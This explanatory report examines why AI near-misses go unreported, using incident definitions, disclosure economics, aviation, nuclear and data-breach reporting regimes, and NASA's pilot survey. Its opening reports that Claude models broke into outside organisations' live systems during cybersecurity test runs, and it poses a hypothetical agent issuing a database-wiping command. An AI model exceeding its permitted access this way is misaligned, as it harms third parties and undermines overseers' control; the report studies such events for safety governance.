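# Under-reporting of AI near-misses: evidence from AI developers, cyber breaches, aviation and nuclear safety

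## How an event becomes a public record, and where it drops out

An AI near-miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because something stopped it. The organisations that build, test and run AI systems hold most of the evidence about such events. These organisations notice some of the events, report fewer to a regulator and publish fewer still, so the public record holds an unknown fraction of what happened. Aviation, nuclear power and cyber security have had the same problem for decades, and researchers in those fields have sometimes checked reports against a second source.

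In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic searched the stored records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the live systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

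Another company's disclosure prompted that search. Without it, all three events would probably still be missing from every list of AI incidents, including Anthropic's own.

### Incident, near-miss and hazard

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or crosses a boundary set for it. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a standing condition that makes either possible. In Anthropic's case, the hazard was a set of test machines with an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

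Official bodies and researchers define these terms differently, so they count different events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that qualify: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms is an AI hazard, a category that explicitly includes near-misses. The OECD's hazard category therefore combines near-misses with risks that have not yet produced any event.

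The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors maintain, covers both harm and "near harm". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot senses its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The guide also excludes, by default, model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. Both rules make sense for a database of real-world harm, but they leave out much of what an AI developer would call a near-miss, since developers test heavily and build in safeguards.

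Two years after the database launched, its editors had a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate tier of "issues" for these submissions, modelled on databases in aviation and computer security.

The definition of a near miss is broader in cyber security. Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), it is an event that could have compromised data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise", so an event counts whether safeguards or luck stopped it. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) points out that the US standards agency NIST goes further, treating an "imminent threat of violation" of an organisation's security policies as an incident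 in its own right.

Suppose an AI agent working on a company's servers issues a command that would wipe a customer database, and the agent's built-in permission check blocks it. The OECD would call this a hazard, and the AI Incident Database would usually leave it out. Under the EU's cyber definition it is a near miss, while a security team following NIST could log it as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) would also classify it as an incident, because its working definition covers both harm events and near-misses. Two careful people using different definitions could therefore produce counts for the same month that differ by the total number of near-misses.

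People could also disagree about what counts as one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to count a recurring failure once or many times as an unsolved problem in the field. Anthropic's three incidents took place across six runs, four of them against the same organisation, so either three or six is a defensible total.

### The reporting chain

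An event reaches the public record only if somebody detects it, recognises it as a problem, reports it inside the organisation, reports it to an authority, and publishes it.

Detection means that a person or a monitor notices that something happened. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads transcripts (stored records of AI runs, including inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs) and flags suspect behaviour. Storing a transcript doesn't count as detection. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers at AI providers: classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower checks on whatever those classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs. They also cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure is about service operations generally. It gives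 a rough idea of how much people caught that automated monitors missed, but it excludes incidents that nobody detected.

The next stage is recognition, when someone decides whether an alert is real and whether it matters. Staff who face many alerts have to separate real ones from false alarms, and the industry has no standard severity scale to help them. They also need a rule to judge the event against. Ruohonen and colleagues observe that where an organisation has no established security policy, an incident stays implicit and vague. The same problem arises with an AI agent if nobody has written down which systems it may access. Anthropic's test instructions, for instance, did not limit where the model could look.

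The person who recognises the event then has to tell someone who can act on it. This may be easy inside one team, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an AI incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and developers of downstream applications. An "internal" report may therefore be a message from a contractor to a client.

Whether the report reaches an authority depends largely on the law and on what the reporter expects to happen afterwards. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of a reporting system, learning from past events and holding someone accountable for them. They found few systems that manage both, because a firm that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet where reporting is voluntary. Some legal duties to report also cover only realised harm, as with "serious incidents" under the EU's AI Act, so they don't require a company to report a near-miss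 even if it has detected, recognised and recorded it.

The authority or the company decides separately whether to make an event public, and an authority may keep what it receives confidential. Public lists of AI incidents come at the end of this process and depend on every earlier step. The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations, and the OECD's monitor draws on news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor likely captures only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide. Near-misses are probably the least likely to appear in these lists, since newspapers have little to write about when an event has no victim.

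Two delays separate an event from its public record. The detection lag is the time until the responsible organisation notices the event, and the disclosure lag is the time from then until the event becomes public. Members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic put the detection lag for the earliest of the three incidents at roughly three months. The disclosure lag was six days, from 24 to 30 July. A count of public events on any given date leaves out events that will be disclosed later as well as those that never will be.

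Events can also become public without passing through this chain. A victim may complain, a customer may go to the police, or a journalist may discover the event before the company does. These routes increase the number of public events, and they are more likely to reveal events that hurt somebody outside the organisation.

### Capture rate and the hidden-to-public ratio

The capture rate is the share of real events that a record contains. If events reach the record only through the chain, the capture rate is the product of the shares that pass each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation detects 50% of events, recognises 60% of those it detects, and reports 50% of those it recognises (counting internal and external reporting as one step), and that 20% of reported events become public. For 1,000 events, the chain runs as follows.

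| Step | Chance of passing | Events lost | Events left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Recognised | 0.6 | 200 | 300 |
| Reported to an authority | 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Published | 0.2 | 120 | 30 |

The capture rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. The hidden-to-public ratio is the number of events missing from the public record divided by the number in it. For a capture rate *c*, this is (1 − *c*)/*c*, which here is 0.97/0.03, or about 32 hidden events for each public one. None of the four chances is extreme, and three are close to even.

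In this example, "hidden" can mean unknown to the organisation, to the regulator or to the public. The organisation knows of 300 of the 1,000 events, and either never saw the other 700 or mistook them for something else. The regulator knows of 150 and the public knows of 30. For each event it knows of, the organisation is unaware of about 2.3 others, the regulator 5.7 and the public 32.

Anyone who quotes a ratio for "unreported" events therefore has to say who didn't know about them, and the answer also limits which evidence can help. A confidential survey can find events that staff knew about and kept to themselves, but not events that nobody noticed. Finding those requires searching old logs or comparing the reports with an automatic record.

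The remedies differ too. If the regulator in the example published everything it received, the public ratio would drop from 32 to 5.7. If the other chances stayed the same, perfect detection would only double the public record to 60 events and leave the ratio near 16.

The four chances can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each chance applies only to events that passed the previous step. But all four must describe the same kind of event in the same place. For example, multiplying a detection rate for one company's coding agents by a publication rate for hospital software wouldn't estimate how often either kind of event becomes public.

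Severity has the largest effect on whether an event becomes public. If 10 of the 1,000 events are severe and pass each step with a chance of 0.9, while the other 990 keep the chances above, about two in three of the severe events become public. That is a hidden-to-public ratio of roughly 0.5 to 1, but the ratio for all 1,000 events is still about 27 to 1. Both figures describe the same organisation in the same year, so someone could choose one to reassure or the other to alarm. The setting has a similar effect, since an attempt that a safeguard blocks inside a test is much less likely to be published than a failure in front of customers. A hidden-to-public ratio is therefore meaningful only for a specified severity and setting.

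Capture rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reaching the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, or about one missing collision for every ten on record. Bird strikes often leave physical traces, and several groups of people can report the same one. At least ten other systems also supplied reports alongside the main one. When the capture rate is low, an error of a few percentage points, which would hardly matter for bird strikes, can change the estimated number of hidden events per public one fivefold. A capture rate of 5% means 19 hidden events for each public one, and a rate of 1% means 99.

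### Four older reporting regimes

Regulators in aviation, data protection and nuclear power chose different designs for their reporting systems, long before AI developers faced the same choice.

| Regime | Who reports | To whom | By when | Do near-misses count? | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, voluntarily | The space agency NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration | No duty to file; 10 days to qualify for relief from penalties | Yes, they are its main subject | Reports without identifying details, in a searchable database |
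| Data-breach notification laws (EU and US states) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | EU: the data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high. US: the people affected, and in many states the attorney general | EU: 72 hours after becoming aware. US: varies by state | Generally no | No general EU register; some US authorities post notices |
| Licensee event reports (US) | The company licensed to run the nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 60 days after discovery, with calls within hours for urgent events | In part | The reports themselves, with limited exceptions |
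| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) | A national officer in each participating country | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Promptly, for events at level 2 or above or of international interest | Yes, if safety barriers failed | The rating and a short description |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, started in 1976, is the clearest case of a system built for learning. NASA, which runs it, has no power to punish anyone and removes names from the reports. The aviation authority waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported in time, though this protection doesn't cover accidents. These protections encourage people to report events that no instrument or inspector would have recorded. But filing is voluntary, so the number of reports depends on people's willingness to file as well as on how often things go wrong.

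Section 50.73 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires nuclear plants to file licensee event reports. The rule covers some near-misses, including a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody needed the system that day. The duty to report falls on the company rather than the individual. Recognition can still fail, because an operator may misjudge whether a fault meets the definition.

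Breach notification laws have a narrower scope. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only breaches of personal data, and it exempts those unlikely to put people at risk. If a firewall blocks an intruder, there is no breach to report. These laws therefore produce counts of completed breaches, and counts of failed attempts have to come from other sources.

INES is a scale for telling the public how serious a nuclear event was. It runs from 1 to 7, with a level 0 for events of no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". An event that released no radiation can still get a rating if enough layers of protection failed. INES ratings are a poor basis for counting events because those that reach the International Atomic Energy Agency come mostly from the upper part of the scale. The agency also advises against using them to compare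 the safety of countries or plants.

The EU's 72 hours and the nuclear operator's 60 days both start when the organisation discovers the event. A company that never notices an event therefore can't miss the deadline, and a shorter deadline would not recover the 500 events lost at the first step of the invented chain. AI developers also have a more basic gap, because no near-miss surveillance system for AI is in wide use, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An event that a safeguard stopped is therefore usually recorded only in the company's own logs.

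## Why people and firms do not report

One line of economic theory predicts that firms will disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each analyse a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. Buyers know that the seller knows, so they treat silence as bad news.

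Suppose the safety scores of AI developers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any developer can publish its score for free. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then assume a score of 25 for the silent developers, who must be between 0 and 50, so those above 25 also gain by publishing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain.

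Unravelling happens only if outsiders know the firm has something to disclose. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has received information, and a manager who has received none can't prove it. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and look like a firm with no news.

In the example, if only 75 of 100 developers have measured their scores, the model settles at a cut-off of about 33. Fifty developers publish scores above it, 25 withhold scores below it, and 25 have nothing to publish. The silent developers average about 33, so no developer withholding a score would gain by publishing it. If a share *p* of developers have measured their scores, the cut-off as a fraction of the scale is √(1 − *p*)/(1 + √(1 − *p*)). When *p* is 19%, the cut-off rises to about 47, and nearly half of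 the developers who know their scores withhold them. Customers then rate a silent developer less than three points below the average.

The problem is probably worse for near-misses. A developer that had none last quarter can't easily prove it, and outsiders don't expect anyone to report them, so a developer loses almost nothing by staying silent. The pressure to report returns if outsiders learn that a developer has looked for near-misses. For example, a company that announces a search of its logs will face questions about what it found.

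### When reporting is the cheaper choice

A firm that stays silent still runs the risk that somebody else will expose the event. Let *D* be the cost of reporting, *q* the chance of exposure if the firm stays silent, and *S* the extra penalty for having concealed the event, including fines and lost trust. A silent firm pays nothing if the event stays hidden and *D* + *S* if it comes out. Reporting is cheaper if

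*D* < *q* × (*D* + *S*).

When exposure is unlikely, this is close to *D* < *q* × *S*, which means the loss from reporting has to be less than the chance of exposure times the extra penalty for concealment.

The following figures are invented.

| | Severe event | Near-miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of reporting (*D*) | $20 million | $1 million |
| Chance of exposure if silent (*q*) | 80% | 2% |
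| Extra penalty for concealment (*S*) | $50 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of silence, *q* × (*D* + *S*) | $56 million | $0.12 million |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent |

The firm still hides the near-miss, even though reporting it costs a twentieth as much. To change the firm's choice, a regulator would have to raise the extra penalty above $49 million, raise the chance of exposure to about 17%, or cut the cost of reporting to about $100,000.

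A severe event is much more likely to be exposed than a near-miss because it usually has victims, and other organisations may hold evidence of it, whereas a blocked command may leave only a line in the developer's own log. The cost of reporting also doesn't fall in proportion to the harm, since lawyers have to read the report either way. This cost can be large when a completed cyber breach becomes public. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites an estimate that breached firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, which would be $210 million for a company worth $10 billion. A near-miss would presumably cost much less.

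The extra penalty for not reporting is often small because the law doesn't require a report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to elicit such deception. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. If a model broke into an outside company's server during a test, injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer, the event would probably fall outside both laws. The developer's only penalty for not reporting it would then be damage to its reputation if the story came out.

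Employees face a similar choice. An engineer who misconfigured a test weighs embarrassment and extra paperwork against the chance that a colleague will find the mistake. If the engineer keeps quiet, the firm cannot decide whether to report it. Legal immunity for reporters lowers *D*. Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues for incentives to report AI near-misses, modelled on aviation's confidential, non-punitive system.

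### Audits and penalties

Laube and Böhme modelled a firm's choice of whether to report a security breach when the law requires it to tell an authority. They had in mind the EU directive that NIS 2 later replaced, which was still a proposal when they wrote.

The model has two identical firms. Each decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. A breach at one firm can spread to the other, and the authority can reduce that spread by passing on lessons from the reports it receives. Firms don't detect every breach. Laube and Böhme assume in their worked figures that firms miss 20%, and they consider this optimistic. The regulator audits firms at random, and an audit always finds a breach if there was one. If an audit finds an unreported breach, the firm pays both the disclosure cost and a sanction.

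If audits are the only way a breach can be exposed, solving the inequality above for *q* shows that every firm that knows of a breach reports it when the probability of an audit is at least *D*/(*D* + *S*), and none do when it is lower. If the disclosure cost is a fifth of the sanction, the threshold is one in six. Without audits, even an enormous sanction has no effect, because firms never have to pay it. Audits that are too rare to produce reports can still lead firms to spend more on security, since fewer breaches mean fewer sanctions.

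Laube and Böhme use Germany, which had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, to show how many audits a regulator might need to get firms to report breaches. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator would have to audit more than 50% of these firms, or over 40,000, in each period. If the sanction is raised to 99 times the disclosure cost, the threshold falls to 1%, or 800 audits.

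But a regulator can't tell from an audit whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it, so a penalty high enough to make firms report every breach they detect falls only on firms that missed theirs. Suppose there are 1,000 breaches, each at a different firm, and firms detect 800 of them. If the sanction is 99 times the cost of disclosure and the chance of an audit is 1%, the firms report all 800. The regulator then audits about two of the 200 firms that missed their breaches and imposes the full sanction on both, although neither concealed anything.

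Laube and Böhme conclude that such laws make most sense when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, detection is good and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They add that the last condition lacks empirical evidence. The 2016 journal version also concludes that it may be hard to set sanctions at a level where the law benefits society.

The result is theoretical, and some of its assumptions would not hold for AI developers. Disclosure costs differ between firms, so higher penalties would probably raise reporting gradually. Whistleblowers and journalists would also make exposure more likely. But a real audit would miss some events, especially if the auditor relied on the same kind of monitor that missed them the first time. Audits that find half of all events have to happen twice as often to have the same effect. In the German example, the regulator would then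 have to audit every firm.

### The incentive not to look

In Laube and Böhme's model, a firm pays the sanction whether or not it knew about the breach, which gives it a reason to improve its detection. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), models firms that divide their spending between detecting and preventing breaches. In that model, firms with a duty to report spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although under some enforcement practices they could shift their priorities towards prevention.

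A law that requires firms to report only the events they know about can give them a reason not to look for events. The reporting deadline for EU data breaches and events at US nuclear plants starts at discovery, so a firm takes on the duty to report an event by finding it.

The invented near-miss above shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, if the near-miss becomes public, a firm that did not know about it pays the ordinary cost of disclosure but no penalty for concealment.

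- If the firm never finds the event, its expected cost is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000.
- If it finds the event and conceals it, its expected cost is $120,000.
- If it finds the event and reports it, the cost is $1 million.

Looking is therefore most expensive for the firm that intends to obey the law. The search itself also costs money.

The main reason to look for near-misses anyway is that the firm can fix the fault before it causes something worse. In this example, finding and reporting the near-miss costs an honest firm $980,000 more than not looking. If a severe event would cost $20 million to report, the firm breaks even by looking when the fix has about a one in twenty chance of preventing such an event. Counting the direct damage from a severe event would strengthen the case for looking. A regulator can also weaken the incentive not to look by penalising poor monitoring itself.

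A firm can avoid looking for near-misses without deciding to hide anything. It may delete transcripts after 30 days to save storage, or leave a monitor out of next year's budget. An outsider would struggle to tell these choices from ordinary cost-cutting. If Anthropic had never searched its old test runs, it would not have broken any rule that only requires firms to report incidents they know about.

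### Near-misses that look like successes

People must recognise an event as a problem before they can weigh whether to report it. But experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions under risk at Georgetown University, suggest that people often see a near-miss as a success.

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss similarly to the successful manager, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed. Students showed this tendency, and so did the NASA employees and contractors who took part.

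The second set of studies tested whether near-misses also change what people do. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option.

Surviving a hazard once is only weak evidence that it is less dangerous than it seemed, so it can justify feeling only slightly safer. Suppose someone thinks failure rates of 20% and 40% are equally likely. Their expected rate is 30%, and a single escape should lower it only to about 29%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An engineer could therefore give a sensible probability when asked and still see nothing worth reporting.

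Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called outcome bias, in judgments of other people's decisions. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision more favorably if it turns out well. Their experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found an effect in the same direction.

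Dillon and Tinsley also found the near-miss effect outside space missions. With Matthew Cronin, they asked members of the public and professional risk experts about floods and hurricanes. According to a press release on Newswise, people in both groups who had experienced a near-miss in the study chose less flood insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate.

Whether people relax after a near-miss depends partly on what they notice about it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes another hurricane experiment, in which some participants heard about an earlier near-miss with no consequences, others heard about one with obvious bad consequences, and a third group heard about neither. Those who heard about the near-miss with no consequences were the least likely to take protective measures. They were no more willing to take risks,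 but they felt more optimistic in general, which helped explain the difference. Writing for PreventionWeb, the researchers call a near-miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that the system copes well, and "vulnerable" if they see how close it came to disaster.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier research on farmers, some of which found that they became more careful after a near-miss and some that they took more risks. Management also seems to matter. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research which found that NASA catalogued near-misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched when NASA staff were reporting few near-misses.

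These experiments make it plausible that AI near-misses go unreported because staff don't recognise them as near-misses, but they don't show how often this happens. Participants rated managers, bought insurance and decided whether to evacuate, but they didn't decide whether to file a report. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) also uses a narrower definition of near-miss, limited to good outcomes that depended on chance. Many AI near-misses are stopped by a permission check or a monitor. Staff have better grounds for calling those a success, so they may be even less likely to report them.

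### Reasons to disclose early

Commentators disagree about whether reporting increases a company's legal risk. A written report can give a plaintiff dated proof that the company knew about a fault. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned that a federal database of AI incidents could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants such a database, argued the opposite. She said that a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and that a record of reporting incidents and learning from them is evidence that it did.

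Thierer and Jeanmarie could each be right about different companies. A record of having reported a fault is useful to a company that then fixed it, but documents the negligence of a company that did not. The legal risk of reporting therefore depends partly on whether the company can afford the repair.

The reputational argument for early disclosure is that the news will come out anyway, so a company does better to publish first and explain what it has fixed. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that cyber security problems tend to become public eventually, and that until then only the attackers know about them. This argument is convincing for stolen data, which can turn up for sale, but much less so for a command blocked in a test, because nobody outside the company has anything to sell or leak.

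A careful developer may also have a competitive reason to want more reporting. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued in the same article that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. But statistics only help the careful company if its rivals report too, and if it reports alone, it may look like the company with the worst problems.

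That disadvantage may not last. Once one developer discloses an event, customers and legislators know that such events happen and that developers can find them. In terms of Dye's model, outsiders think it more likely that the other developers have something to disclose, so silence hurts those developers more. Anthropic's search and quick publication in July 2026 fit this account, but a simpler explanation is that outside organisations were involved and the story could easily have come out.

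The strongest reason to doubt that near-misses stay hidden is that a developer may gain more than it loses by reporting one. If nobody was hurt, it can gain a reputation for candour with little harm to itself, demonstrate what its model can do, or support its case for regulation. *D* is then negative, and the developer publishes even if it does not fear exposure. But a developer with these motives would be selective, probably publishing near-misses in which its safeguards worked and leaving out those in which it was merely lucky.

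## Confidential surveys compared with official counts

People who have reasons not to file a report may still describe an event to an interviewer who cannot punish them and will not name them. Researchers can therefore use confidential surveys to estimate how many events staff noticed that are missing from the official record. They draw a random sample of the people who would see such events, ask how many each person experienced in a fixed period, and divide the total by the amount of work those people did, such as hours flown or flights made for pilots. They then scale the rate up to the whole industry and compare the result with the official number. Criminologists have long estimated unreported crime in much the same way.

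If a survey's estimate is *k* times the official count, and both cover the same kind of event, there are *k* − 1 hidden events for each public one. Survey errors matter most when the two numbers are close. An estimate of twice the official count implies one hidden event for each public one, but if the survey overstates events by a factor of two, there are no hidden events. If the estimate is twenty times the official count, the same error lowers the ratio of hidden to public events from 19 to 9.

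### NASA's survey of pilots

The most ambitious survey of this kind in aviation was NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by a factor of five within ten years, but nobody had reliable figures for how often less serious events occurred. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System could not supply them because it holds only the reports people choose to file. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), an audit of NAOMS for Congress, describes how NASA and its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, set out to measure event rates by telephone survey instead.

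The team first studied how pilots remember events. In one experiment, five pilots listed every take-off and landing of the past four weeks from memory, then again at home using their logbooks. The survey's methodologist, Jon Krosnick, concluded from the differences that the questions should cover only the past week. But serious events are rare, and a one-week window would have required far more interviews to record enough of them. The team tried 30 and 90 days, then chose 60 days.

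A field trial with about 600 pilots compared survey methods. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each, and the 70% of pilots who returned them left 4.8% of the questions blank. Telephone interviews cost $85 each, but 81% of pilots took part and they answered every question. Battelle therefore used telephone interviews. When it later invited 1,000 pilots to complete the survey online, only 128 did.

The main survey ran from spring 2001 to December 2004 and reached 29,882 pilots, 25,105 of whom flew for airlines and other air carriers, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). NASA had also planned to interview air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, but never did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* puts the cost at more than $11 million.

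Interviewers asked how many hours and flights each pilot had flown in the past 60 days, then went through a long list of specific events, such as bird strikes, engine failures and landings without clearance. They asked for counts, not opinions. To protect the pilots, they did not ask for the date of an event or which aircraft it involved, and Battelle kept names and answers in separate systems. This probably made pilots more candid, but it also meant nobody could later check whether two pilots had described the same event.

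The survey drew its sample from a list that overrepresented captains and pilots of large long-haul aircraft. The United States had roughly 100,000 airline pilots but no complete list of them. To stay independent of the airlines, the unions and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA used a public register from which pilots could remove their names. Battelle filtered the register for the qualifications that airline pilots usually hold, which left about 37,000 people.

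About 80% of the pilots whom interviewers reached and considered eligible completed the survey. GAO calculated that including pilots the interviewers never located would lower the response rate to between 64% and 67%, depending on how many were eligible. The survey team had planned to check whether the pilots it couldn't locate differed from the others, but dropped the plan.

### The refusal to release the results

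The early national estimates that NASA showed the FAA did not match the FAA's own figures. FAA officials objected that the survey measured pilots' perceptions and asked for extensive changes to the questions. NASA declined most of them because new wording would have prevented comparisons over time. The two agencies had agreed to publish nothing until working groups of outside experts had reviewed the data. Those groups met in 2003 and 2004, saw only summary figures, and disbanded without reaching a conclusion.

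The Associated Press then spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act, but NASA refused. In its final letter, CBS News reported, NASA argued that publication could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines. NASA also cited pilot confidentiality, though the data identified neither pilots nor airlines. An unnamed source had told the Associated Press that the survey's figures were at least double the official ones for bird strikes, near-collisions in the air, and runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission). Press reports put engine failures at four times the FAA's rate.

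The House science committee held a hearing in October 2007. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the letter's wording, according to AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009), but he also told the committee he did not find the survey's figures credible. NASA began releasing edited versions of the data that December. By September 2008, it had put 26,170 responses from air carrier pilots online, with details removed to protect the pilots (NASA, 2008).

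The pilots in this case answered the interviewers' questions, but the agency that paid for the interviews withheld the results. Promising confidentiality removes an employee's reason to stay silent, but it doesn't reduce the commercial or political harm of publishing a high number.

### Which of the comparisons hold up

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the survey at NASA's request and found serious faults in the data. One chapter of its review, *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, lists answers that cannot be right. For example, one pilot reported landing without clearance 303 times in 60 days but made fewer than 14 flights in that time. When an event is rare, a few such answers can make up most of the total.

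| Event | Pilots reporting at least one | Events reported | Events from the most extreme answers | Events left without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing without clearance at an airport with an active control tower | 161 | 541 | 363, from 4 pilots | 178 |
| Precautionary engine shutdown in flight | 215 | 365 | 129, from 6 pilots | 236 |
| Total engine failure in flight | 82 | 132 | 46, from 4 pilots | 86 |
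| Tail strike on landing | 24 | 80 | 59, from 4 pilots | 21 |

Removing four pilots out of more than 25,000 cuts the number of reported tail strikes by three-quarters. Some of these pilots' answers may be typing errors, since an interviewer can easily enter 33 instead of 3. NASA had told Battelle not to challenge pilots' answers, so the interview software contained few checks. Battelle did remove some extreme values before its own analyses, but GAO noted that its method did not account for whether an answer made sense for a working pilot.

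Memory errors can make survey counts too low or too high. Pilots forget minor events, which lowers the count. In the field trial, they also complained that the recall period was too short because they wanted to mention something that had happened just before it began. If pilots are asked about the past 60 days but report everything from the past 90, the rate will be 50% too high. Many pilots also rounded their answers to numbers ending in 0 or 5.

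The engine-failure comparison has a more basic problem, which is that pilots and the FAA can classify the same event differently. A pilot who sees the thrust drop may reasonably report an engine failure, but if a later inspection traces the fault to an accessory or the electronic control unit, the FAA would not record one. The National Research Council concluded that the survey would almost certainly show a higher rate than official sources for this reason alone. The fourfold gap therefore can't be used to estimate how many engine failures went unreported.

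Critics of the survey also said that it counted events more than once. Whether it did depends on the event and on how the analyst scales up the responses. Suppose an engine fails on an aircraft with two pilots. Both may report the failure, but both also report the hours of that flight, so the number of failures per hour flown is still correct. The failure is counted twice if an analyst multiplies the average number of events per pilot by the number of pilots. Battelle often scaled its figures by total flight hours or flights, which largely avoids double counting for events involving one aircraft, although flights with larger crews still get too much weight.

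A near mid-air collision involves two aircraft, so even with perfect sampling, the survey's hourly rate counts each one between two airliners twice. For these events, the survey would find twice as many as a complete official list. Often the second aircraft is a small private one whose pilot was outside the airline survey, so the overall inflation is a factor between one and two. The reported figure of "at least twice as many" near mid-air collisions could be mostly double counting. Runway incursions that involve two airliners are also counted twice.

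These objections apply least to bird strikes, which involve only one aircraft and which pilots can mostly recognise without laboratory analysis. Other researchers, who didn't use the survey, had estimated that up to 80% of bird strikes on civil aircraft never reached the FAA's wildlife database, or as many as four missing strikes for each one recorded. The survey's "at least twice as many" implies at least one missing strike for each one recorded, so both estimates indicate a gap, but they differ on its size. The 91% capture rate that Wei and Heim cite is for commercial aircraft only, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with either estimate. But GAO points out that the FAA required reports only of strikes that caused significant damage, so most of the missing strikes were probably ones that nobody had to report.

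Comparisons over time are also more reliable than the totals, because a constant error cancels out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the rate at which pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers fell from about 800 to about 300 per 100,000 flight hours. The rate of bird strikes, which the attacks would not be expected to affect, rose by only a few percent. So the survey picked up a real change in behaviour rather than pilots becoming less willing to answer. This comparison can't show how many events the official record missed.

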